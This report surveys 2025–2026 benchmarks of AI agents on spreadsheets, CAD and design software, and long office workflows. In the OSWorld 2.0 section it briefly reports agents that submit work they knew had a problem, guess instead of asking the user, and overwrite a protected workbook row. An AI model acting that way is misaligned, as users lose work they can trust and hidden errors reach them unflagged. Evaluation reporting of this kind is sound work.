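Debugging is harder because the instructions don't specify where the errors are or what kind they are. There are ten kinds, including totals that count something twice, mixed units and numbers typed inside formulas. Opus 4.6 did best on wrong plus and minus signs, correcting 86.6% of the affected cells. It did worst on formulas that display an error such as `#REF!`, correcting 18.4%. These errors are easy to see, but `#REF!` means the formula's cell reference is no longer valid, so the agent has to work out from the rest of the workbook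 what the reference used to be.

The 12% debugging score came from a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. The official leaderboard lists only the eight models from March, and Sigurðarson noted in July that nobody else had made a serious attempt at the test. Newer models would probably score higher, but their results on other benchmarks can't show by how much.

### Why the Excel Modeling Benchmark gives higher scores

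Each task in Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) requires building a financial model that would take an expert at least five hours. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.67% on 20 October. That is more than twice the best score on *SpreadsheetBench 2*, but the *Excel Modeling Benchmark* gives partial credit, while *SpreadsheetBench 2* counts only tasks completed in full, except for charts.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.6% on the Excel Modeling Benchmark and 23.7% on SpreadsheetBench 2. The two tests differ in their tasks and harnesses as well as their scoring, so scoring may not account for the whole gap. The 24-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 on the same test is better evidence of progress than a comparison across tests. The top three models, all from Anthropic, scored within one point of each other on 51 test tasks, which is too close to rank them.

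Vals AI tests the structure of workbooks as well as their numbers. It recalculates every workbook in Excel. Some tasks include a switch between optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, and Vals AI checks the results under both. A total typed in as a number instead of a formula would fail if it should have changed. When agents build a workbook from scratch, a judge model also checks whether the formulas refer to the right inputs. Fable 5.1 passed 89% of those formula checks but only 64% of the checks on numbers. A formula that multiplies debt by the interest rate can be correct while the debt figure it uses is wrong, so a reviewer has to check the numbers as well as the formulas.

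Long chains of calculation were hardest. Fable 5.1 scored 70% on leveraged buyouts, which are company purchases made largely with borrowed money, and 87% on summaries of supplied data, where a mistake affects less of the workbook. On MBABench, which marks accuracy, formulas and format together, the best score also fell, from 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks to 72.6 on medium-hard ones.

Fable 5.1 took about half an hour and cost $15.93 per task. GPT-6 Luna scored 68.5% at 14 cents per task, so a usable first draft no longer requires an expensive model. Vals AI warns that a high score means substantial but incomplete work, which a company could not send to a client as is.

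*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) reports much lower scores, partly because it tested chat models from 2025 with a single prompt each. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 0.667 out of 1, and Microsoft's Copilot was second from the bottom with 0.191. Eight of 17 formulas that models wrote to tidy a list of names produced an error in Excel or would not run. An agent with a calculation engine would have detected those errors and could have tried again.

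Thorne's scores are a poor guide to everyday office work because they also include a logic puzzle about astronauts and give the most weight to an unusual measure of disorder in strings of zeros and ones. The auditing tasks are more relevant. In a simple profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 and Copilot found four. In a set of formulas for classifying triangles, the best model earned three of eight points for finding and correcting errors.

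### Assistants inside Excel and Google Sheets

Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into Excel. Users can choose between models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Getting the best from Copilot with Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants based in England. Anthropic offers Claude for Excel, OpenAI has a version of ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets, and Google builds its Gemini assistant into Sheets.

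Microsoft also began testing a COPILOT function in Excel with users in August 2025. *Introducing Excel's New COPILOT Function* (Bastick, 2025) describes how it lets a user put a request to a language model inside a cell, for example to sort customer comments into praise and complaints. Because the model writes the answer, a formula in a cell does not guarantee an exact calculation.

The companies' own evidence is mostly about time saved. Anthropic reports that users of Shortcut, a spreadsheet assistant built on Claude, say they save several hours a day. It also reports that Shortcut's accuracy on a benchmark rose from 7.29 to 8.08 out of 10 when its makers switched to Claude Opus 4.6. Both claims may be true, but Opus 4.6 completed only about a third of the tasks in SpreadsheetBench 2, which Shortcut's makers helped to build. People can still save hours with a tool that usually makes mistakes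 if correcting its work takes less time than doing the work themselves.

Independent tests of the assistants found no advantage from working inside the spreadsheet. For SpreadsheetBench 2, people gave 30 difficult tasks to four products, including Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4%, but none of the four beat the leading models run in the researchers' own harness. In a study by Yen and colleagues, experts who inspected workbooks preferred those made on Claude's website to those made by Anthropic's or OpenAI's Excel assistant. The Excel assistants made more formatting errors and tended to type in results where formulas belonged, although they could use Excel's calculation engine. Developers update these products often, so some of these faults may have been fixed.

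Tests by individual users are more favourable, mainly because the tasks are easier. Career Principles asked four assistants, including Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, to compare two sets of data, and all four got the facts basically right. ChatGPT took about a minute but listed the differences in the chat, where the user couldn't work with them, and Copilot's table was hard to interpret. Office Watch's *Best AI for Spreadsheets* preferred the Claude and ChatGPT websites to those of Gemini and Copilot because the first two show a preview of the finished sheet. A preview is convenient, but in the example above it would show 1240 for both agents.

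*SpreadsheetArena* (2026) asked people to vote on spreadsheets from 16 models, and voters often preferred Claude's. Finance experts found that even highly ranked models did not reliably follow their profession's standards. Voters probably give more weight to a tidy appearance than to sound formulas, which take longer to check.

Accountants' advice is correspondingly cautious. In ICAEW's *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025), Thorne says the models are useful but people have to use them very carefully. For cleaning up data, ICAEW's *AI + Excel Overview* recommends asking the assistant to find problems and propose a plan, then reviewing the plan before letting it make changes. This review could help catch the kinds of failures found in SpreadsheetBench 2, because the plan shows which cells the agent would change.

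### Mistakes in spreadsheets made by people

A fair comparison must also account for human error. Thorne cites decades-old research by Panko and by Powell, Baker and Lawson that found serious mistakes in many spreadsheets in everyday business use. Powell, Baker and Lawson audited 50 such spreadsheets and found errors in roughly 1% to 2% of formula cells, so a workbook with hundreds of formulas probably contains some.

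Opus 4.6 had wrong values in about 10% of the cells it had to change in financial models. This rate isn't directly comparable with the error rates found in audits of people's spreadsheets, which are five to ten times lower. Auditors normally count only the cell where a mistake was made, while SpreadsheetBench 2 also counts every later cell that is wrong because of it. A single wrong growth rate could count as one error in an audit and 200 in the benchmark. The audited spreadsheets had also been in use, so their owners had had time to correct some of the mistakes.

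Finance professionals did the same kind of work when they wrote the instructions and built the workbooks for SpreadsheetBench 2. Reviewers sent back 96 of the 321 tasks (30%) for repair before accepting them. Some of the faults were in the wording, so 30% is not an error rate for the workbooks. But the professionals had other experts solve each task from scratch and compare the results, a check that few ordinary spreadsheets get.

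## 2025 to 2026: design, 3D and engineering software

A design file, like a workbook, contains more than appears on the screen. An image in Photoshop is a stack of layers, each with its own name and position. A scene in Blender, a free program for 3D modelling and animation, is a list of objects with sizes, positions, materials and links to one another. A model can read this structure as text and change it with commands, but it can tell little from the text about how the result will look. An agent in a design program therefore tends to work in a loop. It reads the structure, writes commands or Python, has the program draw a picture of the result (a render), looks at the picture and corrects what is wrong.

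### One request in Blender

Suppose a user asks an agent to put the lamp on the desk. The agent's first call returns a summary of the scene, with all lengths in metres:

```
Desk   location (0, 0, 0.375)   size (1.60, 0.80, 0.75)
Lamp   location (2, 0, 0)       size (0.20, 0.20, 0.40)
```

The third number in each bracket is the height. The desk is 0.75 m tall, and its location is its middle, 0.375 m above the floor. The model assumes that the lamp's location is also its middle. It adds half the lamp's height to the height of the desk, gets 0.95, and writes two lines of Python for Blender to run:

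```
lamp = bpy.data.objects["Lamp"]
lamp.location = (0.5, 0.2, 0.95)
```

Blender runs them without an error. The model asks for a render, and in the picture the lamp floats 20 cm above the desk, because whoever made the lamp put its reference point at the base. The model now has Blender find the lamp's lowest point and moves the lamp down by the difference:

```
lowest = min((lamp.matrix_world @ Vector(c)).z for c in lamp.bound_box)
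lamp.location.z += 0.75 - lowest
```

A second render shows the lamp standing on the desk.

The picture showed the mistake, but fixing it required a measurement, and a gap of one millimetre would probably not have been visible in the picture. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on writing programs for mechanical parts, found a similar limit. When a picture of the finished result replaced the written instruction for changing a part, every model's score fell to almost zero, because a picture shows the shape but gives no numbers. Models also answered questions about a part better from its program than from images of it. Measurements, however, would not show that the lamp now hides the painting behind it from the camera.

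### Connectors that edit and connectors that look things up

Until recently, people who wanted such a loop mostly had to build it themselves. On 28 April 2026, Anthropic's *Claude for Creative Work* (2026) announced a set of ready-made connectors for creative software. They differ in whether they can touch the user's work:

| Connector | What Claude can do with it | Can it change the user's work? |
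|---|---|---|
| Autodesk Fusion | Create and modify 3D models | Yes |
| Affinity | Adjust batches of images, rename layers, export files | Yes |
| Blender | Analyse scenes and write scripts that change many objects | Yes |
| Resolume | Control live visuals in real time | Yes, during the show |
| SketchUp | Make a first 3D model for the user to refine | It makes a new one |
| Ableton | Answer from the official product documentation | No |
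| Splice | Search a catalogue of music samples | No |

As Anthropic describes it, the Ableton connector lets Claude draw on Ableton's manuals but doesn't open the user's track. Claude can give a musician good advice about why a track sounds muffled, but if it writes as though it had heard the music, it is guessing. Adobe's connector, by contrast, offers more than 50 tools from Photoshop, Premiere and other programs. Blender's developers built their connector on MCP, so other companies' models can use it as well.

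Models gained access to more programs later in the year. Adobe's tools became available in ChatGPT in August, the 3D animation program Cinema 4D gained built-in MCP support in September, and Adobe opened Creative Cloud to outside agents in November. Access is therefore less of an obstacle than it was. The quality of the work depends on the model, and it is hard to measure for most creative work, though not for mechanical parts.

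### Parts with dimensions

Engineers draw mechanical parts with computer-aided design (CAD) software. In parametric CAD, the file stores the steps that build the part and the dimensions that control them. If an engineer places four bolt holes 10 mm from the edges of a plate and then widens the plate, the holes move with the edges. A file that holds only the finished shape can look the same at first, but its holes won't adjust when someone changes the width, just as a total typed into a spreadsheet doesn't update when the other numbers change.

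*CAD-Assistant* (Mallis, Karadeniz and colleagues, 2024) presented an early agent for this kind of work. It used GPT-4o, with no extra training, to control the open-source program FreeCAD. As in ReAct, the model alternated between planning in words and acting, in this case by writing Python code for FreeCAD to run. The output it received could include a list of lines and arcs as well as a rendered image.

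One CAD-Assistant example starts with a drawing of a square with rounded corners, made of separate lines and arcs. The drawing looks finished, but nothing connects its parts, so if an engineer moves one side, it separates from the rest of the shape. CAD-Assistant first called a function that returned the drawing as both text and an image. It then added rules in stages, starting with rules that joined the ends of neighbouring lines and arcs. Later rules kept the straight sides horizontal or vertical, gave the four arcs the same radius and made each arc meet its sides smoothly. Before applying a rule, the agent could call a function to check how the rule would affect the drawing.

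CAD-Assistant ran its commands and inspected the results because, according to Mallis and colleagues, models cannot reliably predict the combined effect of their commands. Rounding one edge, for example, may change several neighbouring surfaces. CAD-Assistant did better than GPT-4o without the tools, and better than programs trained for one task on large collections of drawings. GPT-4o answered more questions correctly when lines were given as start and end points in JSON than when they were given in the more abstract form that earlier researchers had used.

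### A gearbox that builds but does not turn

FreeCAD reports an error if it can't build a shape, so an agent can usually keep trying until it has a valid file. *CAD-bench*, a benchmark from 2026, tests what such files are worth. It has 17 tasks. Three are easy (a cube, for example), four are medium, six are hard, and four require parts that work together, namely three gearboxes and a matching pair of threaded parts. The checking software measures dimensions and positions, analyses the shape of screw threads, and puts the gearboxes into a simulation of moving solid parts. The overall score gives the most weight to the functional tasks:

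```
overall = (1 × easy + 2 × medium + 3 × hard + 4 × functional) ÷ 10
```

The best of 32 agent runs, by GPT-5.4 mini in the Codex harness, scored 67.7% overall, with 100% on the easy tasks, 96.8% on the medium, 78.7% on the hard and 36.8% on the functional. The average agent run scored 14.1% on the functional tasks. Models that had to write the program in one go, without tools, averaged 3.7%.

The gap between valid files and high scores is clearest for the right-angle gearbox, which has to carry rotation around a corner. Agents produced a valid 3D file in 31 of 32 attempts (96.9%), but their average score was 4.0%. Gear teeth have to interlock without overlapping and the gears have to sit on their axles, but an assembly can fail either requirement and still look like a gearbox.

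To make sure that the simulation catches this, the benchmark's designers fed it faulty parts of their own. One was a solid bridge between the two axle holes of a simple gearbox. The bridge builds without errors, has plausible holes and is about the right size overall. But it is one rigid piece, so it can't pass on any rotation, and it scored zero, while a working pair of gears scored 96.2%. (No agent submitted the bridge.)

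Another of the designers' faulty parts, a bolt and nut with no thread, scored 40.6% on the threaded-pair task because some of its dimensions were right. Agents produced a valid file in 93.8% of their attempts at that task but averaged only 7.1%, so most attempts must have had errors beyond the thread.

The scores of individual agents are much less certain than the overall pattern. GPT-5.4 at high effort in Codex scored 47.9% on the functional tasks in a run without web access and 5.0% in a run with it. Web access is unlikely to have lowered the score that much. A run includes only four functional tasks, so one working gearbox can add up to 25 points. The runs also date from April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and other models that are much better at CAD. How well these would do on the gearboxes is unknown.

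### The same model at 95.9% and at 56.9%

Five months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, ahead of 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (The Claude score comes from a modified version of the test.) These scores don't show that models had gone from designing gearboxes that don't turn to almost perfect engineering, because BenchCAD measures something else.

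BenchCAD contains 17,900 parts from 106 families, such as springs, brackets and drill bits. In its main building task, the model gets four views of a part and writes a program in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD. The checking software then compares the volume of the result with the volume of the original:

```
overlap = volume that both parts fill ÷ volume that at least one of them fills
```

For example, a steel plate measuring 100 by 60 by 10 mm has a volume of 60,000 mm³, and four bolt holes 5 mm wide would remove about 785 mm³. A model that omits all four holes still reaches an overlap of 59,215 ÷ 60,000, or 98.7%, even though the plate can't be bolted to anything. Zhang and colleagues measure the overlap on a grid of 64 cells a side, so a cell on this plate is about 1.6 mm wide, and a hole half a millimetre too narrow would barely change the result. They write that such a part "passes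 the eye but fails the caliper", so they also report measures of fine detail and of whether the program uses the right operations.

CADGenBench, another benchmark from 2026, builds more of this into the score itself. As CADGenBench's *Metrics* page explains, an invalid solid scores zero, and any other part gets a weighted average of three numbers. The shape score combines volume overlap with a comparison of the surfaces. The interface score measures whether the holes, slots and other features that have to fit a neighbouring part have the right size and position, and each group of features counts only as much as its worst member. The topology score compares the number of separate pieces, through-holes and internal voids. For the plate without holes, the result is roughly:

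```
score = 0.4 × shape + 0.4 × interface + 0.2 × topology
      ≈ 0.4 × 0.98  + 0.4 × 0         + 0.2 × 0.04   ≈ 0.40
```

The same plate gets 98.7% on one measure and about 40% on the other. CAD-bench is stricter still, giving 17.6% to a flange (a flat ring for joining pipes) that was missing all four bolt holes.

The most direct comparison for GPT-6 Astra is *Parametric CAD Bench v3* by Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), who work for gNucleus AI, a company that develops CAD software with AI. The benchmark's 100 tasks require an editable FreeCAD file, not just a shape. In September 2026, Astra scored 56.9%, while the best of 13 systems, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, scored 61.0%. The gap is too small to establish a ranking between them.

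Part of the explanation is strictness. A part whose volume is off by 1% or more gets no credit for volume, so the plate without holes, which is off by 1.3%, would get none. The software also looks up each required dimension in the file, and the two scores combine as follows:

```
s      = 1 − (wrong or missing dimensions ÷ 10), but never below 0
reward = 2 × g × s ÷ (g + s)

g = geometry score,  s = dimension score (for parts with ten or more dimensions)
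```

The reward is zero if either score is zero. One task describes a plate with a pattern of triangular openings and 86 dimensions. Opus 5.5 got 74 of them right, but its reward was zero because ten misses are enough to bring *s* to zero. On another task, a connector with a fork at one end, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 44 dimensions right, but the part had the wrong shape, so the geometry score was only 0.265 and the reward 0.419.

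Some good parts probably lost points. The checking software counts a dimension as missing if it can't find it in the expected form, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a correct shape built by an unusual route may lose points for geometry. So Astra's 56.9% doesn't measure how much of its work was useful, and the 95.9% on BenchCAD doesn't measure how many parts would fit. At least one system got a perfect score on only 15 of the 100 tasks.

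The choice of measure can also change which model ranks first. *CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark from MIT despite its name, compared eleven systems on six measures, and their order changed from one measure to the next.

Agents are nevertheless improving quickly on at least one practical job, producing a part from an engineering drawing. On the 40 tasks of this kind in Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 scored 62.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 84.7% in the same harness. Over the whole test, Astra was cheaper and faster than Opus 5.5, at about $3.18 and 14 minutes per task.

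### Parts that change and parts that fit together

None of these 100 tasks has moving parts. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), published in August, is a more recent test of function than CAD-bench. But it used older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave each one attempt without tools. The results are more useful for learning what kinds of mistakes to look for than for judging what agents can do now.

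The eight models produced 1,030 valid parts in 2,400 attempts, and 58.1% of the valid parts broke at least one stated requirement, such as a dimension or a minimum wall thickness. Singh and colleagues then changed one dimension of each part and rebuilt it. In one part, the number meant to set the radius of a flange also moved the circle of bolt holes and the base of a cone. Every version built correctly, but in a simulation of the forces on the part, the version with the smallest radius had a stress of 3.43 megapascals, about three times the 1.15 in the reference design.

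In another part of the test, the models saw two bodies and had to say how they connect, for example as a shaft turning in a hole. They had to name the surfaces that touch, the type of joint and its exact position. In 542 of 960 attempts, the first answer named the right surfaces. In 143 of those it also gave the right type of joint, and in 110 (11.5% of all attempts) the position was right too. All 110 of these joints moved correctly in a simulation, so the simulation caused none of the failures.

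Benchmarks give conflicting results on whether changing a part is easier than creating one. In CADEngBench, models did much better at editing, passing 59% to 72% of those tasks but meeting all requirements in only 5% to 30% of the parts they made from scratch. In BenchCAD's first results, from May 2026, models scored lower on editing than on writing a new program. In Parametric CAD Bench, the lowest scores come from tasks in which the agent builds a part and then modifies it. Astra has the highest score on these 30 tasks, at 44.4%, and all 13 systems failed the same five.

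The two benchmarks disagree mostly because their tasks differ. In CADEngBench, the model starts with a working part and makes one limited change. Parametric CAD Bench supplies only text, so the model has to create the part first, and a mistake in the original also spoils the modified version. Success also depends on how the part is built. In CADEngBench, edits succeeded in 247 of 248 cases when the part was built up from a single independent body, but in only 40% to 46% of cases when later steps joined or cut earlier ones. Most real designs are of the second kind, so a high average for editing can overstate how well a model would edit them.

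There is also little evidence about commercial engineering software. FreeCAD and CadQuery are free, so researchers can include them in a test that anyone can run. *CADWorld* (2026), a test in which agents operate FreeCAD through the screen, explains that SolidWorks and Siemens NX, which many companies use, can also be operated through either the screen or commands, but their licences make a public benchmark difficult. Good results in FreeCAD are encouraging for those programs, but they don't show how well agents can use them.

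### What a measurement can settle

Software can check much about a mechanical part without human judgment. It can measure a hole, test whether a bolt fits it, rebuild the part at another size and turn the gears. An agent can run some of these checks before it hands over its work, provided it has something to compare the part with. Engineers often project a finished model back into flat drawings and compare these with the original drawing. *DrawScore* (2026) automates this comparison and gives the result as a score. Because the request includes the original drawing, an agent can make several versions of a part and keep the one that matches it best. On most measures, this gave better parts than a single attempt.

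Editing a 3D model is harder when the request comes from a designer's own idea. McCarthy and Perrett (2026) of Autodesk, which makes Fusion, had professional designers request changes to existing 3D models. The designers could talk, rotate the model and draw on it while the researchers recorded a video. A different group of professionals then made the requested changes to provide a human standard. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the same changes, with up to ten rounds of inspecting and refining their work.

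When a designer asked for wheels, Sonnet 4.5 did nothing useful, Gemini added them in unexpected places, and GPT-5.2 followed the request perfectly. Over the whole set, CAD experts found far fewer of the models' edits acceptable than of the professionals', and even GPT-5.2, the best of the three, was well behind. All three models are now old, so the finding about scoring is more durable. McCarthy and Perrett also rated the edits with geometric measures and with a vision model as judge, and neither agreed strongly with the experts.

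That is a reason to be cautious about automatic judges of design. *Text-to-CAD Benchmark*, for instance, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate whether a part is functional and whether a factory could make and assemble it. Such a rating can cover requirements that nobody has turned into a measurement. But a convincing appearance can mislead a model judging a gearbox, just as it can mislead a person looking at the rigid bridge.

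In illustration, film and music, there is often no reference to measure the work against. Software can confirm that every layer has a name, that an image is 3,000 pixels wide or that a lamp touches the desk, but not that the lamp belongs there. The arguments for and against these connectors roughly follow this distinction. For designers, the best argument for them is that they help with dull tasks, such as renaming layers, exporting files in six sizes or learning an unfamiliar program, where mistakes are easy to see and the designer gives up no decision that matters. Anthropic makes the same argument, and adds that Claude can't replace taste or imagination.

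The case against these tools is strongest when the result looks finished. A designer who gets a complete scene or part has to work out which of its many small choices were deliberate, and that may take longer than making it. CAD-bench lists some expected benefits, including cheaper prototypes and devices adapted to people with disabilities, but also warns that people may trust a generated part that no engineer has reviewed. Misplaced trust in a poster usually leads only to a reprint, but however good the render of a load-bearing bracket looks, someone has to check the drawing, the material and the forces before anyone makes it.

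## 2026: tasks that take hours and cross several programs

An ordinary office task might start in an inbox, continue in a spreadsheet and end in a company portal. A high score on short tasks is weak evidence that an agent can do this kind of work. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on the repaired version of the first OSWorld. But a typical task in that test takes a person about two minutes, and few involve more than two applications. An agent can do well on it without having to apply a rule it read an hour earlier or notice that a new email has changed the request.

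That month XLANG Lab, the group behind the first test, published OSWorld 2.0. It has 108 tasks, and a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for one of them. Claude Opus 4.7, making one tool call at a time, averaged 318 calls per task, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld. (The count depends on the agent as well as the task, and GPT-5.5 averaged only 150.)

Live websites had broken many of the older tasks, so the researchers now host 31 services themselves, including an email inbox, a bank and a team chat. They can send an agent a new message while it works and inspect every account afterwards. In some tasks, a language model plays a user and answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. A small team of trained annotators created about 90% of the tasks after studying the software and reading about how people use it. Few tasks came from interviews with people who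 do these jobs, so the tasks are realistic but not a representative sample of office work.

### One expense claim

One task begins with the request "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." Almost everything else the agent needs is somewhere on the computer:

1. A guideline, already open as a PDF, gives the account codes and the rules for uploading documents.
2. The receipts and electronic tickets are in Gmail, and the agent has to match them to charges in a bank account.
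3. The employee's details are in an earlier expense report.
4. A new email arrives during the work and changes what the agent should claim.
5. Part of the evidence is inconsistent, and only the user can explain it.
6. The agent has to complete the forms in an old-fashioned portal, attach the documents, review the claim and submit it.

Opus 4.7 transferred much of the evidence to the form, but by the time it submitted the claim, it had lost some exact details of the daily allowances and attachments. No single step is hard for an agent that can read a screen and click accurately, but it is difficult to keep all the details correct until the end.

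### Partial score and full completion

The checking software inspects the final state of the files and accounts against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score (the average share met) gives some checkpoints more weight than others, while full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every one. Two agents with the same partial score can differ greatly in full completion, as in this example of three tasks with ten equal checkpoints each:

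| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 70% | 67% |
| Agent B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 70% | 0% |

Agent A's user gets two finished jobs and one to redo, while Agent B's user has to find three mistakes in every job without knowing how many there are.

In the June results, Opus 4.8 had the best partial score, 54.8%, and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, so it met about 43% of the weighted checkpoints on the tasks it didn't complete. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% but fully completed only 13.0% of the tasks. It cost about $25 per task, compared with $72 for Opus 4.8.

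Both full completion and partial credit can mislead. Under full completion, an agent that misses one trivial detail scores the same as one that does nothing, so XLANG Lab added partial credit. But a claim that meets 26 of its 27 checkpoints may be useless if the missing one is the correct amount. Full completion can also be very low when partial scores are high. Anthropic reports that on 1,235 legal tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 19.1% of the tasks.

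### How small errors accumulate

Part of the difficulty of long tasks is simple arithmetic. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of introducing an error that the agent never corrects, and one such error spoils the task. If the errors are independent, the chance of success after *n* calls is 0.99ⁿ:

| Calls | Uncorrected errors per call | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% |
| 318 | 1% | 0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 4% |
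| 318 | 0.1% | 0.999³¹⁸ ≈ 73% |

In the last row, the agent makes mistakes as often as before but catches and repairs nine in ten of them, which almost offsets the task being more than ten times as long.

As in the financial models, real errors aren't independent, since misreading one rule on daily allowances can lead to ten wrong figures. This clustering leaves more attempts free of errors. If the same number of errors came in groups of five, about 53% of 318-call attempts would contain none, instead of 4%. But clustering also makes errors harder to repair, because an agent that has misunderstood a rule will probably misunderstand it again when it checks its work. Many calls, such as scrolling down a page, can do little damage.

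GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in XLANG Lab's comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer.

The number of calls is only part of the explanation. Opus 4.8 averaged 190 calls per task when it made one at a time and 482 when it could send several together, and it did slightly better in the second case. Some short tasks were hard for other reasons. On one hotel-booking site, an advertisement keeps moving around the page. A person closes it, but an agent working from screenshots clicks where the close button was a few seconds earlier. Of the tasks that take people under half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents, meaning the five models tested averaged below 30% on them.

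The researchers also classified what the agents were doing at each stage. Recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% of each model's activity, even though the agents failed most of their tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps, so allowing more steps didn't help by itself.

### What the agents got wrong

XLANG Lab read the records of the attempts and found that agents could usually click and write code well enough but mishandled information.

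Agents would read a constraint at the start of a task, such as a required file format or naming rule, and ignore it at the end. The researchers attribute some of this to agents keeping early findings only in their compressed reasoning, where details can disappear over hundreds of steps.

**They missed information that arrived during the task.** In a task about purchase orders, a new chat message cancels one of the rules while the agent is working on a different request. A later correction changes the budget and the list of permitted suppliers. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed one colleague's approval. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases.

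Weaker agents guessed instead of asking for missing information. One task, an application for a US exchange visa, required financial evidence that wasn't on the computer. The simulated user could have helped, but these agents submitted the form incomplete.

Agents often skipped verification, assuming that a form's contents were right because they had submitted it. Some noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

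Some kinds of failure affect the scores more than others. Only ten of the 108 tasks change while the agent works, and only six require it to ask the user something. Better handling of messages and questions could therefore have rescued only a small part of the roughly 86 tasks that the best agent left incomplete. The agent has to work out unstated facts in 43 tasks, and it has to keep track of many items also in 43. For three models, the researchers checked whether each agent had reached such a difficulty and failed because of it, since an agent that gives up at the login page hasn't shown that it can't follow a changing budget.

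### The scores since June

Scores rose quickly over the summer. GPT-6 Astra's partial score of 72.6% in September, at about 40 minutes per task, is for the offline subset, the tasks that work without internet access. The published results differ in so many ways that the last column of this table matters as much as the scores:

| Model | Partial score | Full completion | Tester and version |
|---|---|---|---|
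| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | XLANG Lab, June tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab, June tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% | Anthropic, August tasks with further fixes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, August tasks with further fixes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | none listed | OpenAI, August tasks, offline subset |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | none listed | OpenAI, August tasks, offline subset |
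| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | none listed | Google, August tasks, offline subset, best of three runs |

The figures for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon come from Steel.dev, which lists no full-completion score for them or Astra. Anthropic's November score for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, 89.3% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, is also partial. Fable 5.1's 41.7% is therefore the best evidence of how often a leading model finishes one of these jobs. It is about twice Opus 4.8's rate in June.

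Some of that increase comes from changes to the test. XLANG Lab revised the tasks in August, and Anthropic added fixes to the setup and grading that it had reported to the researchers. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 again, these changes raised its partial score from 70.6% to 75.4%. However, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task that its safeguards interrupted, which probably lowered its result a little.

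It is also unclear whether Fable 5.1 beat Astra. OpenAI left Fable 5.1 out of its comparison because of the modified tasks and grading. It did include Opus 5, which scored 70.2% on the offline subset in a run by the benchmark's researchers, 2.4 points below Astra.

Even a single tester's results can vary widely. Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, lists Opus 5 twice at maximum effort, with full-completion rates of 44.3% and 31.4%, and doesn't explain the difference. The gap is about 14 tasks, larger than the gaps between many of the models. Such differences are too small to explain the general rise since June, but they make a precise ranking impossible.

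### Business workflows without a screen

An agent that fails in OSWorld 2.0 may have misread the screen or mismanaged the task. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) rules out the first possibility because its agents work only through programming interfaces, without a screen. Its tasks are based on patterns of use at Zapier, a company that connects business applications, and cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources.

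A task of this kind might be to record a cancelled contract in the customer database, tell the account manager and cancel the next meeting, following company policy. The agent gets one instruction and has to find the right functions among 47 simulated applications, read the policy documents and ignore distractions that the researchers planted. The task counts as complete only if every record is right at the end. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, there are also checks for things that should not have happened, so an agent can't pass by emailing everyone in the hope of reaching the right person.

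When AutomationBench appeared in April 2026, the best score was 9.9%, according to Mostly Serious' *What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (2026). In OpenAI's September comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, Fable 5.1 31.4%, Opus 5 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1%. Progress has been fast, but the best agent still left well over half of the workflows incomplete or wrong, which more accurate clicking can't fix. Agents also fail this way on tasks that aren't very long, since AutomationBench allows up to 50 steps and they rarely use them all.

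### Professional work in 55 fields

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) argued that high benchmark scores had not led to much economically useful work in many professions because the usual tests didn't measure sustained work of real value. For their own test, more than 300 industry experts contributed tasks in 55 fields, such as calculating legal fees from a billing register or simulating how molten plastic fills a mould. Software compares each result with a hidden reference solution. XLANG Lab points out that only 34% of the public tasks use graphical software as the main tool, so this is mostly a test of professional work with code, files and commands.

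Agents' Last Exam results can be reported as an average score with partial credit or as the share of tasks fully passed, and the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's launch table gives GPT-6 Astra 59.3% on the test. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, that figure is Astra's average with partial credit, and its full pass rate is 34.2%. The best agent on that version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, averaged 63.2% and fully passed 38.2%.

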